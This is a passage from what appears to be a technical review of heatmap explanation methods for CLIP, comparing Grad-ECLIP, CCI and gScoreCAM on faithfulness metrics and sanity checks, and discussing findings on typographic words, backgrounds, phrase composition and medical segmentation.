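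A second test uses COCO pictures and their captions. It measures how often CLIP ranks the altered picture first when given that picture's caption.

| Method | ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | ImageNet insertion (higher is better) | COCO deletion | COCO insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.383 | 0.249 | 0.171 | 0.125 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | 0.180 | 0.147 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.172 | 0.103 |
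| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.171 | 0.154 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.179 | 0.142 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.132 | 0.142 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.125 | 0.158 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.065 | 0.181 |

CCI is best in every column and Grad-ECLIP is second. CCI's lead is largest on COCO deletion, where its accuracy falls to about half of Grad-ECLIP's. CLIP Surgery matches Grad-ECLIP on ImageNet insertion but does much worse on deletion. On COCO deletion, it is slightly worse than raw attention, which ignores the prompt.

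Agarwal and colleagues' figures for the older methods are nearly identical to those in *Grad-ECLIP*, so they probably reused them rather than repeating the measurements. They say they replaced deleted pixels with random noise, so CCI's lead is a fair comparison only if the *Grad-ECLIP* measurements did the same.

The significance tests are also weaker than they look. In most columns, *Grad-ECLIP* compares the two best methods with a paired t-test, and it often reports a p-value below 0.001. The test treats the pairs as independent, but they are successive steps on two curves, and each step differs from the one before by only 0.5% of the pixels. This makes the p-values too small. The large gaps are still unlikely to be due to chance, given the 50,000 pictures.

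A more basic problem is that accuracy depends on a prompt's score relative to other prompts' scores, whereas most of these maps explain the CLIP score for one prompt. If lettering in an image raises every class name's score equally, a map that marks the lettering would correctly explain the raw score but still do badly on deletion, because removing the lettering doesn't change which name scores highest. Tracking the CLIP score itself would test maps like gScoreCAM's more directly.

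Average Drop has a different problem with CLIP. It divides the fall in score by the original score, so the result depends on where zero is. If a mask lowers the cosine from 0.30 to 0.24, the drop is only 20%. But after the cosines are multiplied by 100 and passed through a softmax over competing prompts, the same change could turn a near-certain label into an unlikely one.

### Good outlines with poor deletion scores

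*Grad-ECLIP* also tests localization on 12,419 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. The table shows how often the map's brightest point lies on the object, the share of the map's total value that lies there, the average precision of the pixel ranking, and the IoU with the outline. The last column repeats the ImageNet deletion result.

| Method | Brightest point | Share on object | Average precision | Mask IoU | Deletion |
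|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.405 | 0.125 | 0.342 |
| M2IB | 0.264 | 0.356 | 0.400 | 0.147 | 0.363 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.404 | 0.141 | 0.456 | 0.248 | 0.285 |
| GAME | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.407 | 0.089 | 0.336 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.576 | 0.398 | 0.461 | 0.347 | 0.312 |
| Grad-ECLIP without location weights | 0.836 | 0.441 | 0.516 | 0.331 | 0.254 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.287 | 0.246 |

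CLIP Surgery has the best mask IoU of the seven methods but only the fourth-best deletion score. Its maps give nearly the same high value to the whole object. That produces a good outline, but the first steps of the deletion test then remove pixels from all over the object instead of the few that matter most. For example, if CLIP recognises a dog mainly by its face, an even map of the whole dog has a high IoU but ranks the dog's pixels poorly by importance.

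The two versions of Grad-ECLIP show the same conflict within one method. Leaving out the location weights raises mask IoU from 0.287 to 0.331, because the map highlights more of the object, but it makes the deletion score slightly worse.

But localization and faithfulness don't always conflict. Grad-ECLIP is best on the other three localization measures as well as on deletion. ImageNet pictures mostly show one main object, and CLIP often does use that object, so a faithful map will often highlight it. Faithfulness conflicts mainly with measures that reward covering the whole object. *Grad-ECLIP* warns that good localization doesn't necessarily indicate faithfulness.

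### Do the maps help people predict CLIP?

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict the model's behavior. *Grad-ECLIP* reports a study in which 34 people saw pictures with two captions each and guessed which caption CLIP would score higher. Everyone judged five pictures without heatmaps and then five with Grad-ECLIP's explanations. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0%, or from 115 to 136 correct answers out of 170.

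The order of the two rounds weakens this result. The study put the round without heatmaps first so that the explanations couldn't influence it, but this gave people more practice before the second round. They also saw another set of examples with CLIP's scores before that round. Different people saw different pictures in each round, which rules out easier pictures as the cause, but not practice.

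The reported p-value of 0.032 fits a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.066, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study also had no group that saw heatmaps from another method, so it can't show that Grad-ECLIP's maps are more useful than those from methods such as Grad-CAM.

### The missing test of gScoreCAM

Chen and colleagues tested gScoreCAM on localization but reported no deletion or insertion results. *Grad-ECLIP* and Agarwal and colleagues leave gScoreCAM out of their comparisons, and no later paper appears to report such results for it. There is good evidence about where gScoreCAM's maps fall, but no direct evidence from deletion or insertion tests that the marked regions drive the CLIP score.

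Computing time may be one reason for the gap. *Grad-ECLIP* shows a few example maps from RISE but leaves perturbation methods out of its numerical tests, partly because they need so much computation. In the paper's timings, RISE took 6.24 seconds per picture and Grad-ECLIP took 0.017.

A test of gScoreCAM would still be practical. At the 7.4 seconds per map that Chen and colleagues report, one old graphics card could make maps for all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures in a little over four days. Deletion and insertion would then need 200 forward passes per picture, fewer than the 301 gScoreCAM uses to make each map.

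Score-CAM's results on VGG16 are a reason to expect gScoreCAM to do reasonably well on ResNet CLIP, but they can't replace the test. VGG16 was trained on ImageNet labels, and Chen and colleagues found CLIP's channels much noisier. gScoreCAM also discards 90% of the channels, and a region that affects the score may appear only in those.

### Pictures unlike the training data

Deletion, insertion and Average Drop all test the model on damaged pictures. CLIP learned from ordinary internet pictures, which rarely have holes filled with grey or noise. If the score falls when the bird is removed, the cause may be the loss of the bird or the unfamiliar hole left in its place.

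Comparing methods on the same pictures only partly solves this problem, because the deleted regions differ in shape from one method to another. Deleting 5% of the pixels as one compact patch leaves most objects recognisable, but deleting the same number as scattered dots could disturb textures all over the picture and lower the score further, even if no single deleted pixel mattered much.

Masking results also depend on whether the hidden area is made black, noisy or blurred, which Agarwal and colleagues criticise in earlier methods. In the water ouzel picture, black pixels remove the water completely but create a strange shape. A blurred stream looks more natural but may still look like water, in which case the test would underestimate how much the water matters.

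ROAD (Remove and Debias), a variant that Domeniconi and colleagues use, fills each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its surroundings. It runs the test in two directions. One run removes the most important pixels first and the other removes the least important first. The result is the average difference between their scores:

$$\text{ROAD}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\left(f(X^{\text{least}}_k)-f(X^{\text{most}}_k)\right),$$

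where $X^{\text{least}}_k$ and $X^{\text{most}}_k$ are the pictures after removing a share $k$ of the pixels. They use shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Damage that lowers both scores equally cancels out, but damage that depends on the shape of the hole does not.

### Methods that resemble their own test

Methods that use masking to weight channels have an advantage on tests that also use masking. Score-CAM gives a channel a high weight if the picture masked by that channel has a high score. Average Drop then masks the picture with the combined map and gives a better result when the score is high. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this similarity when they introduce the weights. Grad-CAM doesn't have this advantage because its weights come from how tiny changes to the channels affect the score.

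The same applies to CCI and deletion, because CCI ranks regions by how much the score falls when it hides them, which is nearly what deletion measures. But CCI hides regions by blocking attention between patches, whereas the deletion test replaces pixels, so CCI does well on the test only if its ranking also holds when pixels are replaced.

The comparison is arguably fair if "important" means that removing a region lowers the score, since the best method is then to remove regions and measure the change. But this also makes the result less informative. CCI's lead over Grad-ECLIP shows that it predicts the effects of hiding regions well, which may not carry over to other meanings of importance.

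Opti-CAM, which tunes its channel weights to maximize the masked picture's class score, shows that optimizing for such a test can produce misleading maps. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tuned it for a low Average Drop and ran it on their network, in which a strip at the bottom of the picture can't affect the output. Opti-CAM's maps were more active in that strip than Grad-CAM's, at 32.7% against 22.7% of the map's size on one set of pictures and 32.0% against 21.6% on the other. Opti-CAM isn't penalized for marking the strip, because leaving it visible doesn't lower the score.

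### Trivial maps with excellent scores

Average Drop has no penalty for marking too much. Poppi and colleagues demonstrated this with Fake-CAM, a map that has the value 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top left pixel. The masked picture is then almost identical to the original. These are the results on VGG16, all in percent:

| Method | Average Drop | Average Increase | Deletion | Insertion |
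|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |

Fake-CAM explains nothing, but it beats every real method on Average Drop and Average Increase. Its Average Increase is close to 50% because removing one corner pixel raises the score slightly about as often as it lowers it.

Fake-CAM scores poorly on deletion because its map doesn't rank pixels usefully, so they are removed in an arbitrary order. Insertion is less reliable at detecting this problem. On VGG16, Fake-CAM's insertion score is worse than Score-CAM's but much better than Grad-CAM's.

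To fix this, Poppi and colleagues proposed ADCC, which combines Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the map's average value, so it is high for maps that mark everything. Coherency measures how similar the map stays when the method runs again on the masked picture. ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus complexity and one minus Average Drop. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so Fake-CAM gets 0.01%, compared with 81.66% for Score-CAM and 53.52% for Grad-CAM on VGG16.

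Domeniconi and colleagues defeated ADCC with HalfCAM, which has the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. The masked picture is just a darker copy, which the network can usually still recognise. The map never changes, so its coherency is perfect, and its complexity is only 0.5. If the darker picture loses no score at all, ADCC is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{1-0.5}+\frac{1}{1-0}}=0.75.$$

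That is almost the same as the 75.27% that Poppi and colleagues report for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. HalfCAM doesn't score well on ROAD, because it provides no useful order in which to remove pixels.

To find out which measures are reliable, Domeniconi and colleagues made pictures where they knew what a good map should mark. They pasted circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trained four networks to name the shape. The backgrounds came from the same distribution for every shape, so they didn't help identify it. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers then produced maps with ten explanation methods and could compare each measure's scores with how closely the maps matched the shapes.

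Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the true quality of the maps, both on the shapes and on FunnyBirds, an artificial dataset of birds with removable parts. ARCC, Domeniconi and colleagues' own version of ADCC that replaces Average Drop with ROAD, was the best measure on the shapes. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

The known answer is imperfect because the network may not use the whole shape. It could distinguish a square from a triangle by a few corners, and a faithful map of those corners would match the full shape poorly. Marking the background is still an error when the background contains no clues. The tests also used ordinary classifiers, so the results don't show which measure works best on CLIP.

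Even so, the results make Score-CAM's low Average Drop on VGG16 weak evidence. Its lead on deletion is smaller but deserves more attention. In 2025, Cai repeated the warning about Fake-CAM and called for better measures, but still relied mainly on ADCC, Average Increase and a version of Average Drop that hides the marked region.

Deletion, insertion and ROAD use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so they ignore how much the values differ. A map with values between 0.50 and 0.51 gets the same result as one that runs from 0 to 1 if both rank the pixels in the same order, even though a viewer would see a nearly uniform haze in the first and a sharply marked object in the second.

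### What happens when the network forgets everything

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. At each stage, they compared the new map for the same picture with the original. If a map stays the same after all the learned weights have been replaced, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

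Grad-CAM passed the test because its maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, produced almost the same map from the random network as from the trained one. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without any training.

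In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can't have learned what a handwritten zero looks like in general. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit, while Grad-CAM's maps changed and became more disconnected.

The result was hard to judge by looking at the maps. With some methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had been randomized, even though the positive and negative values had lost almost all relation to the original. Wang and colleagues concluded that Score-CAM passed the first test, but their evidence is one figure of example maps, with no measurements.

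A class activation map can also pass the randomization test easily, because randomizing the layers below the target layer changes the channels themselves. Even a plain average of all the channels would change. Testing the channel weights requires randomizing only the layers above the target layer. For gScoreCAM on ResNet CLIP, that would mean randomizing the attention pooling while keeping the channels unchanged.

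Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail this test because the task is too simple. If a picture contains nothing but a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so correct maps for the two will look alike. They therefore made tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, a network saw two ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and had to name the one from a certain group. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on this task, because it marked only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the random one.

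*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a useless method can pass the randomization test. The test often measures similarity with SSIM, an index that compares small patches of two images. Two maps of independent random noise have an SSIM near zero, so a method that draws noise without using the network gets an excellent result.

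They also explain why part of a faithful map should stay the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can use it, whether its weights are learned or random, so the grass should be dark in both maps. Channels with large values also tend to keep a strong influence on the output after the layers above them are randomized, which is especially relevant to maps built from channels.

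The randomization test and the masking tests can rank methods in opposite orders. Guided Backpropagation did worse than three gradient methods under randomization, but Binder and colleagues found that it clearly beat them when parts of the picture were replaced with a blurred copy. The randomization test can still rule out a method whose map never depends on the network. But how much a map changes is a poor basis for ranking methods, and passing the test is little evidence that the map marks the right region.

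### Heat where the network can't see

In a stricter test, part of the picture cannot affect the output, so any heat the map shows there is certainly wrong. Taimeskhanov and colleagues do this for a single picture with their blind strip.

A map with the same value everywhere would get 49% for that strip, because the strip covers 24% of the picture and the measure takes the square root of the summed squares ($\sqrt{0.24}$). Score-CAM's figures of 19.9% and 18.5% are well below that. In terms of squared values, only about 5% of its map lies in the strip. EigenCAM, which ignores the class, got 51.7% and 55.8%, slightly worse than a uniform map. Score-CAM's error is therefore moderate, but a viewer could still mistake the second animal for part of the evidence.

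Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the problem can arise in an untrained network. Their example is a small network with random weights and no connections from the lower half of its grid to the output. Grad-CAM's channel weights are then as likely to be positive as negative, so the weighted sum in a cell in that half is above zero about half the time. The final ReLU keeps the positive sums and sets the negative ones to zero, so the average heat is positive wherever the picture isn't blank. The proof covers only untrained networks with one layer after the channels, which is why the experiment on a trained network matters.

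Rao and colleagues designed a similar test with four pictures in a grid. The network processes each picture separately and gives each its own classifier, so a picture in one corner can't affect the score for another. Two opposite corners show the same class. A method that marks everything resembling that class will mark both, although only one can have affected the score. They tested eleven methods, including Score-CAM, and some marked regions that couldn't have affected the score.

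They also found that some differences between methods almost disappear when all of them use the same layer. Grad-CAM normally reads the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the short step from there to the output, while many gradient methods have to explain the whole network. The CLIP comparison also mixes layers. Grad-CAM uses patch tokens from the second-to-last layer, Grad-ECLIP uses the last attention layer, and CCI blocks attention throughout the network. Part of Grad-ECLIP's lead over Grad-CAM may come from the layer it uses rather than its formula.

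Neither group ran its test on CLIP, but gScoreCAM could make the same error because it also gives each channel a single weight for the whole image.

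## What have such maps revealed about the objects CLIP relies on?

A word written on an object can change how CLIP classifies the object. Goh and colleagues reported this weakness in 2021 as the typographic attack, and Chen and colleagues later examined it with gScoreCAM. Other researchers have used heatmaps to study how often backgrounds mislead CLIP and whether it connects adjectives with the right nouns. The maps helped find these weaknesses, but the best evidence about their causes comes from changing the picture or the network.

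### An apple labelled "iPod"

Chen and colleagues' example uses two photographs of a Granny Smith apple. In the second, a piece of paper on the apple reads "iPod".

| Prompt | Plain apple | Apple with the paper |
|---|---|---|
| "Granny Smith" | 85.6% | 0.1% |
| "iPod" | 0.4% | 99.7% |

If CLIP's logit scale is 100, the cosine similarity for "Granny Smith" is about 0.05 higher than for "iPod" in the first picture and about 0.07 lower in the second. The percentages don't show whether the "Granny Smith" score fell, the "iPod" score rose, or both.

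The gScoreCAM maps for "Granny Smith", "iPod" and "background fence" mark different regions. Chen and colleagues conclude that CLIP can tell the apple, the iPod and the background apart. They argue that it gives the wrong answer only because the scene contains several objects, which makes asking for a single label ill-posed.

This is partly right, because the classifier has to choose one prompt and the softmax turns a small lead in cosine similarity into near certainty. But the picture contains only the word "iPod", not the device, and most people asked to name the object would say "apple". Having two candidates explains why the prompts compete, but it doesn't explain why the prompt matching the written word scores higher.

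gScoreCAM's maps can't explain that either, because the method treats each prompt separately. Its channel weights add up to 1 whether the prompt's score is high or low, so the map for "Granny Smith" could look much the same at 85.6% as at 0.1%. A map of how far "iPod" outscores "Granny Smith", such as a softmax Grad-CAM map, would suit the question better.

The two photographs are stronger evidence than the maps because adding the paper changed CLIP's answer. A third photograph with a blank piece of paper would show how much of the change comes from the word and how much from covering part of the apple.

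### Attention heads that respond to text

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, traced much of the written word's influence to certain attention heads in the last fifth of ViT CLIP's layers. They first trained a small network to describe each head's output as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then used two scores to find the heads that respond to text:

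- **Clarity** is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the pictures that activate a feature most. It is high for a feature that responds to Siamese cats, because the pictures look alike. It is low for one that responds to lettering, because product labels, posters and watermarks appear in very different pictures.
- **Text attribution** uses pictures with a word added along one edge. It measures how strongly the patches with the word support a feature, compared with the other patches.

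Liu and colleagues tested the selected heads by making the class token attend only to itself in them, so that these heads could no longer pass it information from the patches. The table shows how often CLIP named the object correctly, averaged over five vision transformers. The last three columns give results for sets of pictures with misleading words.

| Version of CLIP | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
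|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Without heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Without heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The Disentangling set resembles the apple example. It has 171 pictures of everyday objects and words on sticky notes. Switching off the heads chosen by clarity raised accuracy from 45.6% to 82.4%, even though CLIP still had to give one label per picture, so the single-label task can't fully explain the errors. However, the result supports Chen and colleagues' other claim, because CLIP could recover the right answer only if it still had information about the object.

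The heads seem to detect the look of writing more than readable words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letters, text attribution ranked the heads almost identically on ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.978) and similarly on the larger ViT-H/14 (0.794). On ViT-B/16, a blank or solid border gave a ranking that predicted the effect of switching off each head about as well as real words did, so some of that model's "text" heads may respond to any border.

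Switching off heads also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, by at most one percentage point on average. The largest model, however, lost about three points when the heads were chosen by clarity. Switching off a head only when its output was unusually strong cut that loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the benefit.

All five models are vision transformers. Chen and colleagues designed gScoreCAM for ResNet CLIP, which has attention only in its final pooling step, so written words may affect it through a different mechanism.

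### How often do backgrounds mislead CLIP?

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI, which hides clusters of similar patches and measures the drop in score, to sort the errors of ViT-B/16 by cause:

1. Take a picture that CLIP misclassifies and compute the CCI map for the class that CLIP wrongly predicted.
2. Outline the objects with GroundedSAM, a tool that finds and outlines whatever a text names. The text is the class name followed by "foreground objects", so a bucket next to the animal also counts as foreground. Everything else is background.
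3. Compute the map's IoU with the foreground and with the background, and use these to assign the error to one of them.
4. For each foreground error, give the names of the correct and predicted classes to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and ask whether the two look similar.

In one foreground error, CLIP labeled a chimpanzee as a siamang, a kind of gibbon, and the map correctly highlighted the face. In a background error, CLIP chose the label "croquet ball" and the map highlighted a grassy field.

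Agarwal and colleagues applied this to ImageNet and to CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs that other researchers built to test CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. CounterAnimals has an easy half and a hard half, and the hard half is meant to show animals in unusual surroundings.

| Dataset | Background errors | Confusions between similar classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.1% | 46.6% |
| CounterAnimals | 6.7% | 60.4% |

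These are percentages of CLIP's errors, not of all pictures. The remaining errors are foreground errors between classes that don't look alike, such as when CLIP names a different object in the scene.

On CounterAnimals, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy half and 46.6% of the hard half, but backgrounds accounted for similar shares of the errors (6.23% and 7.26%). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a drop in accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on backgrounds.

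Background errors occur in 2.0% of all pictures in the easy half and 3.4% of those in the hard half. They account for only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points by which the error rate rises.

### Two ways to undercount background errors

IoU can favour the foreground when the object is small. Suppose a bird covers 40 of a picture's 196 patches and the background covers the other 156. The map marks 15 patches on the bird and 25 on the background. Its IoU is 15/65, or 0.23, with the bird and 25/171, or 0.15, with the background. If each error is assigned to the region with the higher IoU, this one counts as a foreground error, even though most of the marked area is background.

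The second problem is that the map explains only the wrong answer's score, while the error may come from a low score for the right answer. Suppose CLIP recognises a water ouzel mainly by the stream around it, and a photograph shows the bird on sand. The score for "water ouzel" falls because the stream is missing, and another bird's name scores highest. The map for that name may mark the bird, and the method would then record a foreground error, even though CLIP made the error because it relied on the background.

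### Changing only the background

Agarwal and colleagues made a dataset, COVAR, to test the effect of backgrounds more directly. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place the object in 20 different settings, such as a beach, a living room and a snowy landscape, producing 33,000 pictures.

ViT-B/16's accuracy was on average 23.78 percentage points lower on these pictures than on the originals. It fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. The water ouzel result fits the CCI map that attributed its label to the surrounding water.

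CCI classified 15.6% of the errors on the new backgrounds as background errors, more than twice the share on CounterAnimals. But CLIP misclassified 47.8% of these pictures, so only about 7.5% of the pictures have background errors. At least 16 of the 23.78 points must therefore come from errors that CCI attributes to the foreground, although the editing was supposed to change only the background.

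One explanation is that CLIP relied on the familiar background, which was gone, as with the ouzel on sand. Another is that the editing model altered the object or made the scene look unnatural. Using the same editing model to recreate each object's usual background would help distinguish between these explanations.

COVAR also includes versions of these pictures with further changes, for a total of 396,000 pictures. These are some of the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16:

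| Change | Accuracy | Background errors | Confusions between similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 43.7% |
| Also cropped | 54.8% | 13.1% | 48.0% |
| Also turned upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 37.9% |
| Also seen from a new angle | 26.1% | 16.8% | 31.3% |
| Also with a smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 23.7% |

Changing the viewpoint and shrinking the object lower accuracy by about the same amount, but only shrinking the object doubles the share of background errors. CLIP may rely more on the surroundings when the object takes up less of the picture. The map's resolution could also contribute. An object half as wide as the picture covers seven of the 14 columns of patches, but at an eighth of that width it is narrower than one patch, so CCI can't separate it from its surroundings.

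Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 versions of CLIP and related models and found that larger ones didn't reliably avoid background errors. When objects were small, these still made up 32.7% of the errors of ViT-bigG, one of the largest models.

### How much depends on CCI?

The accuracy drops on COVAR were measured without heatmaps, but the division into foreground and background errors depends entirely on CCI. CCI is a reasonable choice because it did best in the deletion and insertion tests on CLIP. However, those results are averages over pictures that CLIP mostly classifies correctly, while the error analysis uses only misclassified ones. CCI can also miss a region when another region supplies the same evidence.

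The share of background errors is small, so such mistakes could change it considerably. If one in ten of the other errors on ImageNet were really a background error, the share would double from 9.1% to 18.2%. Such mistakes are less likely to overturn the finding that confusions between similar classes are more common, because the gap is much larger. The outlines are probably a minor source of error, since GroundedSAM's masks had an average IoU of 0.93 with the existing ImageNet outlines.

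### Do maps for phrases add up?

The paper that introduced Grad-ECLIP, which weights each patch using attention and gradients, tested how CLIP combines words. It used 60 COCO pictures and three words for each, such as "horse", "young" (which fits the picture) and "white" (which doesn't). It then compared the map for a phrase such as "young horse" with three combinations of the maps for its two words. The table shows the average cosine similarity, where 1 means two maps have the same pattern.

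| Combination | Adjective and noun, fits | Verb and noun, fits | Adjective and noun, doesn't fit | Verb and noun, doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.948 | 0.976 |
| Maximum | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.971 |
| Product | 0.787 | 0.723 | 0.581 | 0.540 |

The sum of the two words' maps comes closest to the phrase's map, and the developers infer that CLIP breaks a phrase into concepts and adds them up. But taking the higher of the two values at each point does almost as well. When the added word doesn't fit, the phrase's map is also nearly the same as the noun's map alone, so a high similarity is weak evidence of how CLIP handles the added word.

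The way Grad-ECLIP works also makes sums likely. For a given picture, the prompt affects the map only through the gradient, which is proportional to the text embedding. If a phrase's embedding is a weighted sum of its words' embeddings, its map must be the same kind of sum:

$$T_{\text{phrase}}=aT_1+bT_2\quad\Rightarrow\quad H_{\text{phrase}}=aH_1+bH_2,$$

where $T$ is a text embedding and $H$ is a map before negative values become zero. The result may therefore reveal more about CLIP's text encoder than about how CLIP looks at pictures.

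The developers also compared maps for single attributes with the outlines of matching objects in 50 computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The average similarity was 0.67 for colours, 0.60 for shapes, 0.58 for materials, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for positions. Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change the map, so CLIP seems to make little use of words for position.

### The right colour on the wrong shape

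If CLIP only adds concepts together, it may fail to connect an attribute with its object, which researchers call the binding problem. A picture of a red square and a green circle contains something green and something square, but no green square. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) made Grad-CAM maps for such a picture with CLIP's ViT-L/14. The map for "a green circle" marked the circle, but the map for "a green square" was split between the two shapes.

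They interpret the split as a binding failure. But no part of the picture matches the whole prompt, so it isn't clear what a correct map should show. If the square raises the score because it is square and the circle raises it because it is green, a faithful map should mark both. A better test would compare CLIP's score for "a green square" on this picture with its score for the same prompt on a picture of a green square and a red circle. If CLIP can't bind colours to shapes, the two scores should be nearly equal.

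In a second example, a dog sits behind a flower pot. The map for "a dog" mainly marked the dog, including its snout and paws, but the map for "a dog behind a pot" was scattered across the dog, the pot and the background. This fits the weak results for position words, but it is only one picture.

It is also unclear whether Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues took the gradient of the prompt's probability, as they first say, or of its similarity score, as they say later. Only the probability gradient depends on the other prompts. They also used the last layer of the image encoder, where Grad-CAM can give misleading maps because the patch tokens no longer affect the score.

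To look for a cause, they measured how 24,576 neurons responded to 500 pictures of simple coloured shapes. Some neurons responded to several features, such as circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of features that shared more neurons were harder to tell apart in CLIP's embeddings, but the correlation was too weak to support the study's conclusion that such sharing is "a key bottleneck".

### Outlining tumours and lungs

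A heatmap doesn't have to explain a score to be useful for finding an object that the user has already named. Koleilat, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues, in *MedCLIP-SAM*, used gScoreCAM to outline tumours and lungs in medical scans without training on outlined examples. They started with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical pictures and texts, and trained it further on about 20,000 medical images with captions. The system then works in four steps:

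1. gScoreCAM makes a map for a prompt such as "brain tumor", using the top 60 channels of the vision transformer.
2. A filter turns the map into a rough outline, taking into account the similarity of neighbouring pixels.
3. The system draws a box around each connected region.
4. SAM (Segment Anything Model), a general tool for outlining objects, receives the boxes and draws the final outline.

Koleilat and colleagues also ran the system with Grad-CAM in place of gScoreCAM. The table gives the average IoU with human-drawn outlines, and the last column shows the results for a network trained on such outlines.

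| Scans | Grad-CAM and SAM | gScoreCAM without SAM | gScoreCAM and SAM | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, ultrasound | 20.79% | 40.43% | 57.97% | 53.15% |
| Brain tumours, MRI | 27.07% | 39.12% | 50.30% | 45.93% |
| Lungs, X-ray | 26.45% | 35.04% | 49.06% | 95.26% |

gScoreCAM beat Grad-CAM by 37.2 points on breast tumours, 23.2 on brain tumours and 22.6 on lungs. This is a much better result than its weak performance on OpenAI's vision transformers would suggest. SAM helps by correcting the outline, which adds 11 to 18 points, so gScoreCAM only has to put the box in roughly the right place.

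The system also did slightly better than the trained network on both kinds of tumour, but far worse on lungs. Its lead on breast tumours is less surprising given that the trained network learned from one collection of ultrasound images and was tested on another.

The same group replaced gScoreCAM with M2IB in the system's second version. M2IB adds noise to find the features that preserve the score. Koleilat, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2024) report in *MedCLIP-SAMv2* that M2IB, combined with their further training of BiomedCLIP, "significantly improved zero-shot segmentation". The second version also uses more elaborate text prompts, so M2IB may not explain all of the difference between the two systems.
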